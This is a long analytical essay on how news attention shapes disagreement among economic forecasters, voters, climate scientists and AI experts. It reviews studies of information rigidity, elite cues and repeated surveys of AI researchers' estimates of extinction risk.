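The 2010 paper compares economic variables to tell the models apart. In the sticky-information model, anyone who updates learns everything, so rigidity should be the same for unemployment as for inflation. If forecasters instead get noisy evidence, rigidity should depend on how noisy the evidence about each variable is and on how long the variable's movements last. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that rigidity does differ across variables, and that those two features explain about 20–30% of the variation across countries and variables.

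Other studies suggest that forecasters' information is both sticky and noisy. In *Inattentive professional forecasters*, Andrade and Le Bihan (2013) used the European Central Bank's survey and found that professionals don't always update, which the simplest noisy-information model can't explain. They also found that professionals disagree even when they have just updated, which sticky information alone can't explain.

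### Natural disasters as a test of attention

Inflation coverage rises partly because inflation rises, so it is hard to tell which of the two changes forecasts. Natural disasters allow a cleaner test because forecasters can't predict most of them and their opinions don't cause them. Baker, McElroy and Sheng (2020), in *Expectation Formation Following Large, Unexpected Shocks*, matched disasters in 54 countries with a large database of professional forecasts.

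In an earlier draft of the paper, Baker, McElroy and Sheng (2017) started from a catalogue of more than 15,000 disasters and concentrated on sudden ones, such as earthquakes and storms. A disaster counted if it killed more than one in ten million of a country's people, caused more than $10 million in damage or affected more than 50,000 people. They measured attention by comparing the number of newspaper articles that mentioned the country in the 15 days after the disaster with the number in the 15 days before.

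Many of these disasters were far too small to change the growth of a large economy. If forecasters revised their forecasts anyway, they were probably taking in other news they had neglected.

Baker and colleagues measured rigidity in seven large economies by applying Coibion and Gorodnichenko's test to forecasts of the next year's growth. After a disaster, the link between forecast revisions and later errors was about half as strong as usual. The link roughly disappeared after disasters with the largest jump in newspaper coverage, about six times the average.

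Baker and colleagues then split forecasters into two groups. Attentive forecasters, about a fifth of them, submitted a forecast in more than 95% of the months they were in the survey. The others submitted one in about 70% of months on average. Forecasters seldom switched groups. The researchers measured disagreement as the distance between each person's forecast and the average forecast.

After a disaster, the inattentive forecasters moved closer to the average, and their forecasts became more accurate. In the 2017 estimates, the attentive forecasters' distance from the average hardly changed, although the draft's summary describes them as moving away from the previous consensus. The published version's summary reports only that disagreement among them "might increase". The evidence that disagreement narrowed among inattentive forecasters is therefore much stronger than the evidence that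 it widened among attentive ones.

Baker and colleagues explain the pattern with two effects. One, the attention effect, is that a visible shock leads inattentive people to update at the same time. In the earlier sticky-information example, a shock that raised the share of informed experts from half to 90% would cut the spread of estimates from 5 points to 3. The disaster adds nothing to the spread if everyone learns of it at once.

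The uncertainty effect applies to forecasters who were already paying attention. After an earthquake, last month's statistics are a poorer guide to the economy, so public evidence becomes less precise. These forecasters then give it less weight and stay closer to their old forecasts. Because the evidence they share is less reliable, their private information also makes their forecasts differ more. In the noisy-information formula, if the starting belief, public signal and private signals all have a precision of 1, the variance across people is 0.11. If the precision of the public signal falls to 0.25, the variance rises to 0.20.

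Forecasters revised their forecasts in about 52% of months, and a disaster raised that share by only 0.9 percentage points, or 2.1 points for the largest tenth of disasters. The whole increase came from the inattentive group, as the theory predicts, but it is too small to account for the estimated halving of information rigidity. Forecasters who revised after a disaster may have done so more thoroughly than usual, or the rigidity estimate may reflect something else that changes after disasters.

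The definition of attention is also rough. A forecaster who submits the same number every month without thinking counts as attentive, while one who studies the economy closely but reports every other month does not.

### News coverage and the speed of learning

Briand and colleagues added their Wall Street Journal and Google Trends indices to Coibion and Gorodnichenko's test, using American professional forecasts of inflation for the next quarter. Without the Journal index, their data from 1998 to 2024 give a $\lambda$ of 0.63, which means that forecasters updated about every eight months. Adding it reduces $\lambda$ to 0.47, or an update every five to six months. Adding the Google Trends index, which starts in 2004, reduces $\lambda$ from 0.64 to 0.53.

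Briand and colleagues conclude that professionals' information rigidity falls when attention is high. That may be right, but their regression adds attention as another predictor of forecast errors rather than comparing periods of high and low attention. Attention predicts the errors well because inflation tended to exceed the forecast when coverage was heavy. Some of what looked like slow updating was therefore a failure to account for whatever the coverage reflected. This suggests that forecasters overlooked news at least as much as it suggests that they learned faster. The 90% confidence intervals for the two Journal estimates, 0.58–0.69 and 0.34–0.59, also overlap slightly, and they take no position on causation.

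In their theoretical model, rigidity can fall even when forecasters learn no more than before. Forecasters always see a public signal about the economy, but firms use it only when attention is high. Prices then become easier to predict because firms base them on information that forecasters already have. In a simulation, the weight that forecasters effectively give to new information rises from 0.58 to 0.74.

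Something similar could happen with AI. Experts may find it easier to guess how governments and companies will respond if everyone is reacting to the same widely publicized disclosure.

Because Briand and colleagues use the average forecast, their results don't show whether forecasters disagreed less. The sticky-information model gives a rough idea. If inflation receives a permanent shock of variance $\sigma^2$ each quarter, the variance across forecasters averages

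$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda^2}\,\sigma^2$$

When $\lambda$ drops from 0.63 to 0.47, the variance of forecasts falls from $1.04\sigma^2$ to $0.60\sigma^2$, so their standard deviation shrinks by about 24%. However, attention usually rises when the economy is changing quickly. If the typical shock were also a third larger, disagreement would return to its original level. This could help explain why Lamla and Maag found that professionals' disagreement depended on the volatility of inflation and not on the coverage.

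### Forecasters who overlooked the public

Professional forecasters can also ignore public discussion that would help them. Aromí and Llada (2024), in *Are professional forecasters inattentive to public discussions?*, compared the inflation forecasts in a survey by Argentina's central bank with 240 million tweets from users who gave Argentina as their location. They measured attention as the number of mentions of inflation divided by the total number of words in the tweets. The forecasts ran from June 2016 to March 2022, and prices rose by an average of 2.7% a month over that period.

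When the index was one standard deviation higher, the following month's inflation exceeded the forecast by an extra 0.4 percentage points on average. Over six months, the extra errors added up to 0.7 points. Aromí and Llada could also predict errors from past data in months they had left out of the estimation, which suggests that forecasters didn't learn from the pattern. Data from another social network gave consistent results.

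The study uses the median forecast, so it can't show whether some forecasters noticed the tweets and others didn't. If some did, the rise in public attention would have widened disagreement. It also covers only about 70 monthly surveys from one country, during a period when sharp falls in the currency repeatedly drove up prices. The result might be different in a country with stable inflation.

Tweets about inflation probably contain information useful to forecasters, because thousands of people are describing prices they see when they shop. The public can't observe in the same way whether an AI system could escape human control, so an AI expert who ignores a rise in public alarm may miss very little. An expert who ignores posts by people who work at AI companies could miss more, since those people may have seen evidence that outsiders haven't.

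### From inflation to AI risk

Governments publish inflation figures every month, so economists soon find out how wrong their forecasts were. A forecast that AI will cause human extinction may never be scored. If extinction doesn't happen, someone who put the chance at 10% could still have been right, and if it does, no one will be alive to check. Coibion and Gorodnichenko's main test requires a known outcome, so it won't work for this question.

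An older test, which the economist William Nordhaus proposed in 1987, gets around the problem by using only the forecasts. If people take in news slowly, a revision in one survey round should be followed by another in the same direction. In the sticky-information model, each average revision is $\lambda$ times the one before, plus the effect of anything new:

$$F_t - F_{t-1} = \lambda\,(F_{t-1} - F_{t-2}) + (1-\lambda) \times \text{change in the informed forecast}$$

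Suppose AI experts raise their average estimate of extinction risk by 2 points after a disclosure and $\lambda$ is 0.6. With no further news, the average should rise by another 1.2 points in the next round and 0.7 in the one after that. Baker and colleagues ran a similar test on economic forecasts and found that revisions tended to continue in the same direction, except after disasters. Researchers could run this test on AI experts by asking the same panel the same question often enough. They would learn how slowly the experts were reacting, but not whether the estimates were accurate.

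The disaster result depends on inattentive forecasters having a sensible average to move towards. Economists who reported more often made smaller errors, and the less active forecasters became more accurate as they moved towards the average. AI specialists, however, range from near certainty of catastrophe to near certainty that it won't happen. A machine-learning researcher who starts reading about the subject after a viral post could end up near either extreme, depending on whom they read. More attention might then widen disagreement among people who previously gave the same low probability because they hadn't thought about it.

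Attention to inflation and attention to AI risk also have different causes. Coverage of inflation often follows a new official figure, which gives every forecaster the same evidence. Coverage of AI risk often follows a person's statement, such as Jacob Coxon's, which adds much less evidence than a new measurement would.

How far ahead experts are forecasting also matters. Baker and colleagues' 2017 draft cites a 2008 study in which Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng estimated how much of forecasters' disagreement came from interpreting public information differently. The share was close to zero for forecasts 24 months ahead and rose to 70% for forecasts one month ahead. If the pattern continues beyond two years, differences in starting beliefs should account for most disagreement about the distant future, and a single piece of news should have little effect on that disagreement. But AI risk may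 not follow the pattern, since one demonstration of a dangerous ability could change people's expectations about the coming decades.

The economic evidence should apply best to short-range questions about AI, such as test scores or company revenue by the end of the year, because experts can check their answers and learn from their mistakes. Researchers could test for an attention effect by checking whether these forecasts moved closer together after a burst of publicity, mainly among experts who rarely update. That would show that publicity can help experts catch up on facts, but they might still disagree just as much about whether the facts point to a catastrophe.

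## Do prominent voices divide experts as they divide the public?

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction against the outcome, so people forming an opinion on it have a reason to adopt the view of someone they trust. Political scientists have studied how voters do this for decades. The best-known account, John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, explains how the public takes its opinions from politicians, officials, journalists and other prominent people.

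### When leaders agree and when they split

In Zaller's Receive-Accept-Sample model, people who follow politics closely receive more of their leaders' messages. They accept the messages that fit their leanings. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of the book, people are critical of a message only to the extent that they know about politics. When a pollster asks a question, people answer by sampling the accepted ideas that come to mind first. Someone who can think of three reasons for a policy and one against would support it about three times in four.

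In this model, the effect of attention depends on whether leaders agree. Suppose 30% of each party's voters support a policy before any leader mentions it. Voters who follow politics closely have a 90% chance of hearing their own party's position, and voters who barely follow it have a 20% chance. Everyone who hears the position adopts it.

| Support for the policy | Voters who barely follow politics | Voters who follow it closely |
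|---|---|---|
| Both parties' leaders in favour | 44% in each party | 93% in each party |
| Party A's leaders in favour, Party B's against | 44% in A, 24% in B | 93% in A, 3% in B |

The attentive voters are nearly unanimous when the leaders agree. When the leaders split, the gap between the parties is 20 points among inattentive voters and 90 points among attentive ones.

The first row resembles what happened in the late summer of 1971, when President Nixon announced wage and price controls. This broke sharply with his administration's policy, but commentators across the political spectrum praised it. A survey of political activists happened to be under way. Zaller (1992), in *The mainstream and polarization effects*, reports that support for controls among Republican activists jumped from 37% to 82% almost overnight, while support among the general public rose by about 10 points over the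 following weeks. Most Democratic activists already favoured controls.

American leaders at first backed the Vietnam War almost unanimously, and then an antiwar faction emerged. Between 1964 and 1966, highly informed liberals turned against the war while moderately informed liberals became more supportive of it. Zaller argues that the moderately informed were still hearing mainly the louder, pro-war message. If liberals had simply been thinking the matter through, it is hard to see why the two groups would have moved in opposite directions.

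Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, defends the model but withdraws some of the conclusions the book drew from it. Zaller had traced new political ideas to science-minded experts, but now thinks interest groups and activists matter more. Leaders also choose positions that they expect voters to accept, so they sometimes seem to be leading opinion when they are anticipating it. And some opinions hardly respond to leaders. In one panel, people's views on abortion in 1982 and 1997 correlated at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 for their party loyalty.

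Prominent voices should have little effect on experts' views on AI risk if experts hold them as firmly as voters hold their views on abortion, but the effect could be large if experts hold them more loosely, as most people hold their opinions on price controls.

### What moved the public on climate change

Climate change is a useful test because scientists and politicians sent the public different messages for years. The share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007, then fell to 28% in 2010, according to Gallup figures from The Journalist's Resource.

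In *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012) combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of US concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010. To find out what caused such swings, they compared the index with extreme weather, the supply of scientific information, media coverage, campaigning by advocacy groups, and elite cues. The cues included press statements by members of Congress, votes on climate bills, and the number of congressional hearings.

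Elite cues and the state of the economy had the largest effects on public concern. Media coverage mattered too, but it mostly followed the cues and the economy. Scientific information had a minimal effect and extreme weather had none. Carmichael and Brulle's *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern*, a follow-up that ran to 2013, again found that elite cues mattered and scientific information didn't, but this time weather had an influence.

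The ranking is somewhat fragile. When Brulle and colleagues added the previous quarter's level of concern to their model, none of the factors remained statistically significant. They left it out, reasonably arguing that it can hide real effects in data like theirs, but other statisticians might have kept it. The index also tracks the average level of concern, not its spread, so it can't show whether the public was dividing.

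*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) used nearly 200 polls to track climate scepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986, and software to track what the news reported party leaders as saying. Scepticism, including among Republicans, moved with these reported statements, especially those from Democrats. Republican voters seem to have reacted against Democratic leaders as well as following their own. The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, similarly argues that Republicans heard about the dangers of climate change overwhelmingly from politicians they opposed.

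Big Think reports that changes in the cues came before changes in opinion, which makes it less likely that Democratic leaders spoke up because Republicans were becoming more sceptical. Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment in which 3,000 Americans read a statement of the scientific consensus along with a cue from a Democratic or Republican politician. The results supported the backlash explanation.

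Cues from prominent voices don't sway every belief about science. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change but was unrelated to their doubts about evolution. Beliefs about evolution, like views on abortion, probably have deeper roots, such as religion.

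### What happened among climate scientists

Climate scientists didn't split in the same way. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews the research, judged that most recent warming was "likely" (at least a 66% chance) due to greenhouse gases. It raised this to "very likely" (90%) in 2007 and "extremely likely" (95%) in 2013. Meanwhile, *Should the Mass Public Follow Elite Opinion?* (Hochschild, 2012) notes that the share of Americans who thought the effects of global warming had already begun rose from 48% in 1998 to 61% in 2008, then fell to 49% in 2011.

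The panel's wording records its official level of confidence, which could rise even if dissenters disagreed as much as before. Direct counts suggest that there were few dissenters. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* (Petersen, Vincent and Westerling, 2019) cites one study in which 2–3% of researchers were unconvinced that humans were changing the climate, and a survey of about 3,000 earth scientists in which agreement was highest among the most expert climatologists. Because these studies cover different groups at single points in time, they are better evidence that agreement was high than of how fast it grew.

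Two decades of cues from politicians divided American voters without visibly dividing climate scientists. One reason may be that the scientists all received the same stream of evidence, including a new global temperature figure every year. In the noisy-information model, shared evidence of this kind always reduces disagreement. Scientists also had a professional reason to read the evidence, whereas voters could adopt their party's position.

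### Disagreement in the news and in the field

A newspaper reader could easily have thought that climate scientists were divided too. Petersen and colleagues compared how often 386 prominent "contrarians", who publicly reject the consensus, and the 386 most-cited climate scientists appeared in about 100,000 English-language media articles on climate change. They took the contrarians from lists of speakers at sceptical conferences, people who wrote a rival to the UN panel's report, and people profiled by a website that tracks climate disinformation. Only 224 of the contrarians had published research on the subject, so some comparisons include only those 224 and the 224 most-cited scientists.

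| Measure | Contrarians | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Media articles, all outlets (386 people each) | 26,072 | 17,530 |
| Media articles, 30 mainstream outlets (386 each) | 2,482 | 2,463 |
| Media articles, 30 mainstream outlets (224 each) | 1,619 | 2,235 |
| Research papers on climate change (224 each) | 3,367 | 12,665 |
| Citations to those papers (224 each) | 130,833 | 992,206 |

Across all outlets, contrarians appeared in 49% more articles than scientists, mostly because of blogs and smaller websites. In mainstream outlets, the two groups appeared about equally often. Among people who had published research, scientists appeared in 38% more mainstream articles but had 7.6 times as many citations, so contrarians got about 5.5 times as much mainstream coverage per citation.

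A reader who came across convinced and unconvinced researchers equally often might infer that experts were evenly split. On a yes-or-no question, an even split has a standard deviation of 50 points. If 3% of researchers are unconvinced, the true standard deviation is 17 points.

These counts can't show how much of all climate coverage went to contrarians, because they compare two groups that are the same size by design and leave out the thousands of other climate scientists who appear in the news. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2020) note in *Addendum* that they counted mentions regardless of context, so an article debunking a contrarian counts the same as one praising them. They also acknowledge that the groups differ partly because they chose people known for public dissent for one list and people known for research for the other.

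Press quotations are a poor guide to the spread of expert opinion, probably on AI as well. Roman Yampolskiy's 99% risk estimate and Yann LeCun's near-zero one make a livelier article than two researchers who both say 5%. A study that measured expert disagreement from press quotations could show an increase after 2023 simply because journalists were writing more stories and looking for opposing views.

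### Do experts follow one another?

Climate scientists may have ignored politicians and still deferred to each other. A simple example of an information cascade shows how this can mislead a whole field. Suppose a series of experts start with even odds on whether a danger is real. Each has private evidence that points to the truth two times in three, and hears only the conclusions of those who spoke earlier. If the first two both say the danger is real, their evidence together makes the odds 4 to 1. A third expert whose evidence points the other way would halve those odds to 2 to 1 and still say the danger is real. Every later expert is in the same position. One time in nine, the first two are both wrong and the rest of the field follows them to the wrong conclusion.

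There is some evidence that professionals herd. In 2000 the economists Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon found that inexperienced stock analysts kept closer to the consensus than their experienced colleagues, and were more likely to lose their jobs after a bold forecast. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues later found that when a star researcher in the life sciences died early, outsiders published markedly more in that researcher's field, which suggests that the star's presence had put them off. The study measured who published, not what people believed, but anyone reading the field's journals while the star was alive would have thought the field more united than it was.

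Herding could also explain some of the economic evidence on attention. In Baker and colleagues' study of natural disasters, the less active forecasters may have become more accurate by copying the consensus rather than by studying the news, since copying a good average also improves a forecast. But Coibion and Gorodnichenko compared different kinds of forecaster and found little sign that concern for reputation was shaping the forecasts.

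Specialists can object that their own evidence is much more reliable than the cascade assumes, which is right two times in three. If the third expert had evidence eight times as likely in a world without the danger as in a world with it, the odds of danger would fall from 4:1 to 1:2, and the expert would contradict the first two. Experts also publish their reasons, so later experts can judge the arguments instead of counting how many people hold each view.

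This reply is convincing for climatologists, who have decades of measurements. It is less convincing for AI risk, because nobody has evidence that strong about extinction and many machine-learning researchers don't know the main arguments. Surveys usually count those researchers as experts, but on this question they may be closer to well-informed voters.

An experiment could measure how far AI experts defer to prominent voices by giving them all the same passage and varying only the name attached to it. Field instead randomly assigned respondents one of four passages: one by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook; one by the technologist Bill Joy; one from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*; and a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. Because each author made a different argument, the design can't separate the influence of a name from that of the reasoning.

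Experts who defer to prominent voices wouldn't necessarily become more divided. Suppose one camp puts the risk at 5% and another at 25%, and everyone moves a fifth of the way towards a prominent researcher who says 50%. The camps move to 14% and 30%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, even though the researcher's estimate is more extreme than either camp's. If the 5% camp instead moves towards a different researcher who says 1%, the camps end up at 4.2% and 30%, and the gap grows to about 26 points. So the effect depends on whether the two camps listen to the same people.

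### Prominent voices on AI

Critics have often said that warnings about extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Participants read five headlines with short summaries about either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines in the style of the New York Times so that their tone would be the same.

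Extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They also raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller, statistically uncertain amount in the third. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. In every group, people thought present harms more likely than catastrophe.

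These results are evidence against a large distraction effect on the public, at least right after people read a few headlines, but they don't show what months of coverage would do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the results also don't show whether extinction warnings divert regulators, research funding or expertise. Such diversion could matter more for experts, whose time and grants are limited.

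Views of AI had also not become tied to party as views of climate change had. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) reports how a national panel of US adults rated scientists on qualities such as competence, honesty and prudence. On a five-point scale, liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did in 2023. In February 2025, the gap was 0.85 points for scientists in general and 0.28 for AI scientists, down from 0.48 a year earlier. Ideology explained 31% of the variation in views of climate scientists and only 2% for AI scientists in 2025. On average, the public rated AI scientists lower than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because people thought AI scientists' work had unintended consequences.

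The survey asked about scientists, not about the danger of AI, and it ended long before Jacob Coxon's post made AI risk a leading political subject in September 2026. By late 2026 prominent people were divided over the danger, but not along party lines. Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats in the Senate, warned about it, while President Trump called the fears a hoax.

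In Zaller's model, this leaves attentive Republicans with conflicting messages from their own side, so they should disagree with each other more than with Democrats. If Trump's view became the party line, or if Democrats made AI safety their cause, Republicans and Democrats should diverge in their views, starting with the people who follow the news most closely. Merkley and Stecula's findings suggest that warnings from Democrats alone could be enough to start this.

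Experts are more likely to be loyal to colleagues, employers and schools of thought than to political parties. The climate case is only partly reassuring about AI, because the leaders who divided the public on climate were mostly politicians, whom scientists had little reason to follow. On AI, the prominent voices include eminent researchers who disagree with each other, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, and a machine-learning researcher could reasonably defer to either.

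If Zaller's account applies to experts, publicity should most divide researchers who follow the debate closely but don't work on the problem themselves. Researchers who ignore the debate would receive no cues, and specialists could weigh the cues against their own evidence. The sticky-information model instead implies that close followers should agree, because they have taken in the same news. To test which account is right, researchers could use a panel survey to ask experts how closely they follow the debate and whose judgment they trust, then check whether disagreement between experts who trust different researchers is greatest among the most attentive.

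## What have repeated surveys of AI experts shown as attention grew?

Nobody seems to have run that test yet, but two projects have asked AI experts the same questions more than once. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016, drawing a new sample each time. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, has surveyed the same people about once a month since mid-2025. Neither project was designed to study attention, and both report the typical answer more often than the spread of answers.

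### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace led all four of these surveys. The experts surveyed had all recently published at leading AI venues, drawn from two conferences in 2022 and six venues from 2023 on. The 2022 survey closed in August, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The next ran in October 2023, after ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the open letters of that spring. The fourth ran in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026, the month Jacob Coxon resigned.

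The table draws on *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. For the newest wave, it uses *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio. Human-level AI here means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

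| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 2,052 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Year by which human-level AI has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Year by which full automation of all jobs has a 50% chance | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Want more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% | 72% |

Experts' forecast date for human-level AI moved by one year in the six years before ChatGPT and by 13 years in the fourteen months around its release. The second shift is too large to be sampling error. It coincided with surges in both publicity and AI capabilities, and the surveys can't show how much each contributed.

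Support for giving safety research more priority rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022, when AI risk was still mostly a specialist subject, and by only four points in the next two and a half years. If publicity had been the main thing persuading researchers, the larger rise should have come later.

Some divisions hardly changed. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. In 2022, 59% of researchers said that concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, and in 2023, after a year of headlines about AI, 55% still said so.

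### Did the researchers' forecasts move closer together?

In a chart in Grace's paper, the band around the average forecast for human-level AI is narrower in 2023 than in 2022. Grace and colleagues warn that the band shows how precisely they know the average, not how much experts agree. Its width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, and the 2023 sample was almost four times as large, so the band would be about half as wide even if opinions were just as scattered.

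The average forecast offers a better clue. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves, so the width of the averaged curve reflects both disagreement between people and each person's uncertainty. In the 2022 survey, the averaged curve reached a 10% probability in 2029 and 50% in 2060, a gap of 31 years. In the 2023 survey, it reached them in 2027 and 2047, a gap of 20 years.

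From 2022 to 2023, the 10% and 50% dates both moved nearer, and the gap between them narrowed by about a third in years. The gap didn't narrow relative to the wait, since the 50% date was 5.4 times as far away as the 10% date in 2022 and 6 times as far in 2023.

In a preprint with the same title, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that 44% of the researchers surveyed thought their view of the timing differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher's, 46% moderately and 10% a lot.

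### The unchanged 5%

Grace and colleagues also asked people to suppose that human-level AI exists and to divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The median answer for the extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In a separate 2019 survey by an overlapping team, the median was 2%.

Answers changed more than the median suggests. Between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. With samples of 559 and 2,704 people, that ten-point drop is more than four standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, more than a quarter of the 2022 respondents quit before the end, compared with 5% in 2023, which could have changed who was left to answer.

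So fewer researchers gave high estimates in the year when AI risk reached the front pages. It is harder to say whether the spread narrowed. The standard deviation must be at least the distance between the mean and the median, which fell from 9 points to 4, and at most $\sqrt{m(100-m)}$, where $m$ is the mean in percent. It was therefore between 9 and 35 points in 2022 and between 4 and 29 points in 2023.

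The ranges overlap, so the published summaries don't rule out that the spread of answers grew. It probably shrank, because high answers became less common while the middle did not change. Anyone could settle this with the anonymized answers that Grace and colleagues have released.

The 2024 figures in the press come from a more direct question about the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose only from 16% to 18%.

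A small shift in answers was enough to double the median. People tend to answer this kind of question in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them answer 10% or more. Averaged over the three wordings of the question that Grace used, the share answering 10% or more was about 47% in 2023 and 51% in 2024.

Portfolio also reports that 26% of the 2024 respondents put the chance at 25% or higher. About half of the answers were below 10%, so they were still far apart. Neither Portfolio nor SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the same survey, gives a standard deviation to compare with the 23 points of 2023.

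On the question about outcomes, high estimates became rarer after the first burst of publicity, while on the question about extinction they became slightly more common by the end of 2024. This is not much of a trend, and because the questions differ, their results can't safely be combined into one series.

AI experts stayed divided over how fast AI should progress. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked what pace over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one. In 2024 the figures were 34%, 29% and 34%. Although the total for a slower pace barely changed, the share of all respondents who chose "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%.

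*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This would be a large change of opinion if they had answered Grace's question. But the two results may not conflict, because someone can want the most advanced systems to slow down and still like the general pace of AI research.

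The surveys themselves have also attracted public attention. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the paper on the 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. Researchers who answered later surveys may have known that the earlier median was 5%, and some of the median's stability could come from respondents repeating that figure. Only about 10% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and the rest had the most reason to rely on a familiar number.

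### The same people, nine months apart

AI Impacts draws a new sample each time, so its surveys can't show who changed their mind. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that included some of the researchers who had answered in 2016. Their forecasts for human-level AI had moved later, but the group was too small to be conclusive, and the change was not statistically significant.

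LEAP is much larger, with 339 experts at launch, though not all of them answer every wave. *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 of them, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The subject changes from wave to wave, from science to AI research to robotics, so most questions can't show a trend.

Wave 8 of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, was the first to repeat an earlier question. The question, from the summer of 2025, was how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Answers use a scale from the forecaster Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is on a par with the rise of humans. Each person gave a probability for each level, and the institute used these to calculate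 the average level they expected.

| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 levels to 0.17. The gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

Superforecasters may have changed their views more because they had been further off. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. If superforecasters were correcting that mistake, they would have moved closer to the experts even without news coverage. The public had made a similar mistake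 but hardly changed its views, despite the headlines.

The institute's summary doesn't show whether opinions within the expert group moved closer together, because it gives no standard deviation for either date. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% ended up within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than that and 11% fell by more. These shares don't show this either, because the spread narrows if the people who rose had started low and widens if they had started high.

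One figure is a possible sign of narrowing. The share of matched experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely level grew from 38% to 53%. If everyone else was one level away in both waves, half above and half below, the standard deviation of people's most likely levels fell from 0.79 to 0.69. But if the remaining 47% were two levels away by the second wave, it rose to 1.37. Narrowing seems more plausible, though the summary doesn't rule out widening.

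The individual changes were large compared with the average change. If they roughly follow a bell curve, the shares above imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels, more than four times the experts' average rise. Experts interpreting the same news differently would produce this pattern, but so would imprecise answers. People who have held the same opinion for nine months won't give exactly the same percentages twice, and a random error of about 0.6 levels in each answer would produce all of this movement even if nobody changed their mind.

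A third round of answers would help separate real updates from noise, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests may be possible with a panel like LEAP. If the earlier changes were noise, about half of each person's movement should reverse, on average, in the next round. If people had really changed their minds, their answers should stay where they are, and if they were slow to take in the news, their answers should keep moving in the same direction.

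In Wave 8, experts also forecast when artificial general intelligence will arrive, assuming it does so this century. Their median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The 26 years between the last two dates reflect the typical expert's uncertainty, not disagreement among experts. The experts were strictly forecasting when most LEAP panelists will agree that such AI exists, so the result is a forecast of opinion. Critics had objected to how the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented an earlier question of this kind, and the institute revised the text.

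### What the panel expected before September 2026

The best baseline for experts' views before Coxon's post is Wave 9 of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, and asked about catastrophe. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as AI directly causing more than 10% of the people alive to die within five years. The experts gave separate answers for a world where, by 2030, AI is only a capable assistant and for one where it matches or surpasses the best humans.

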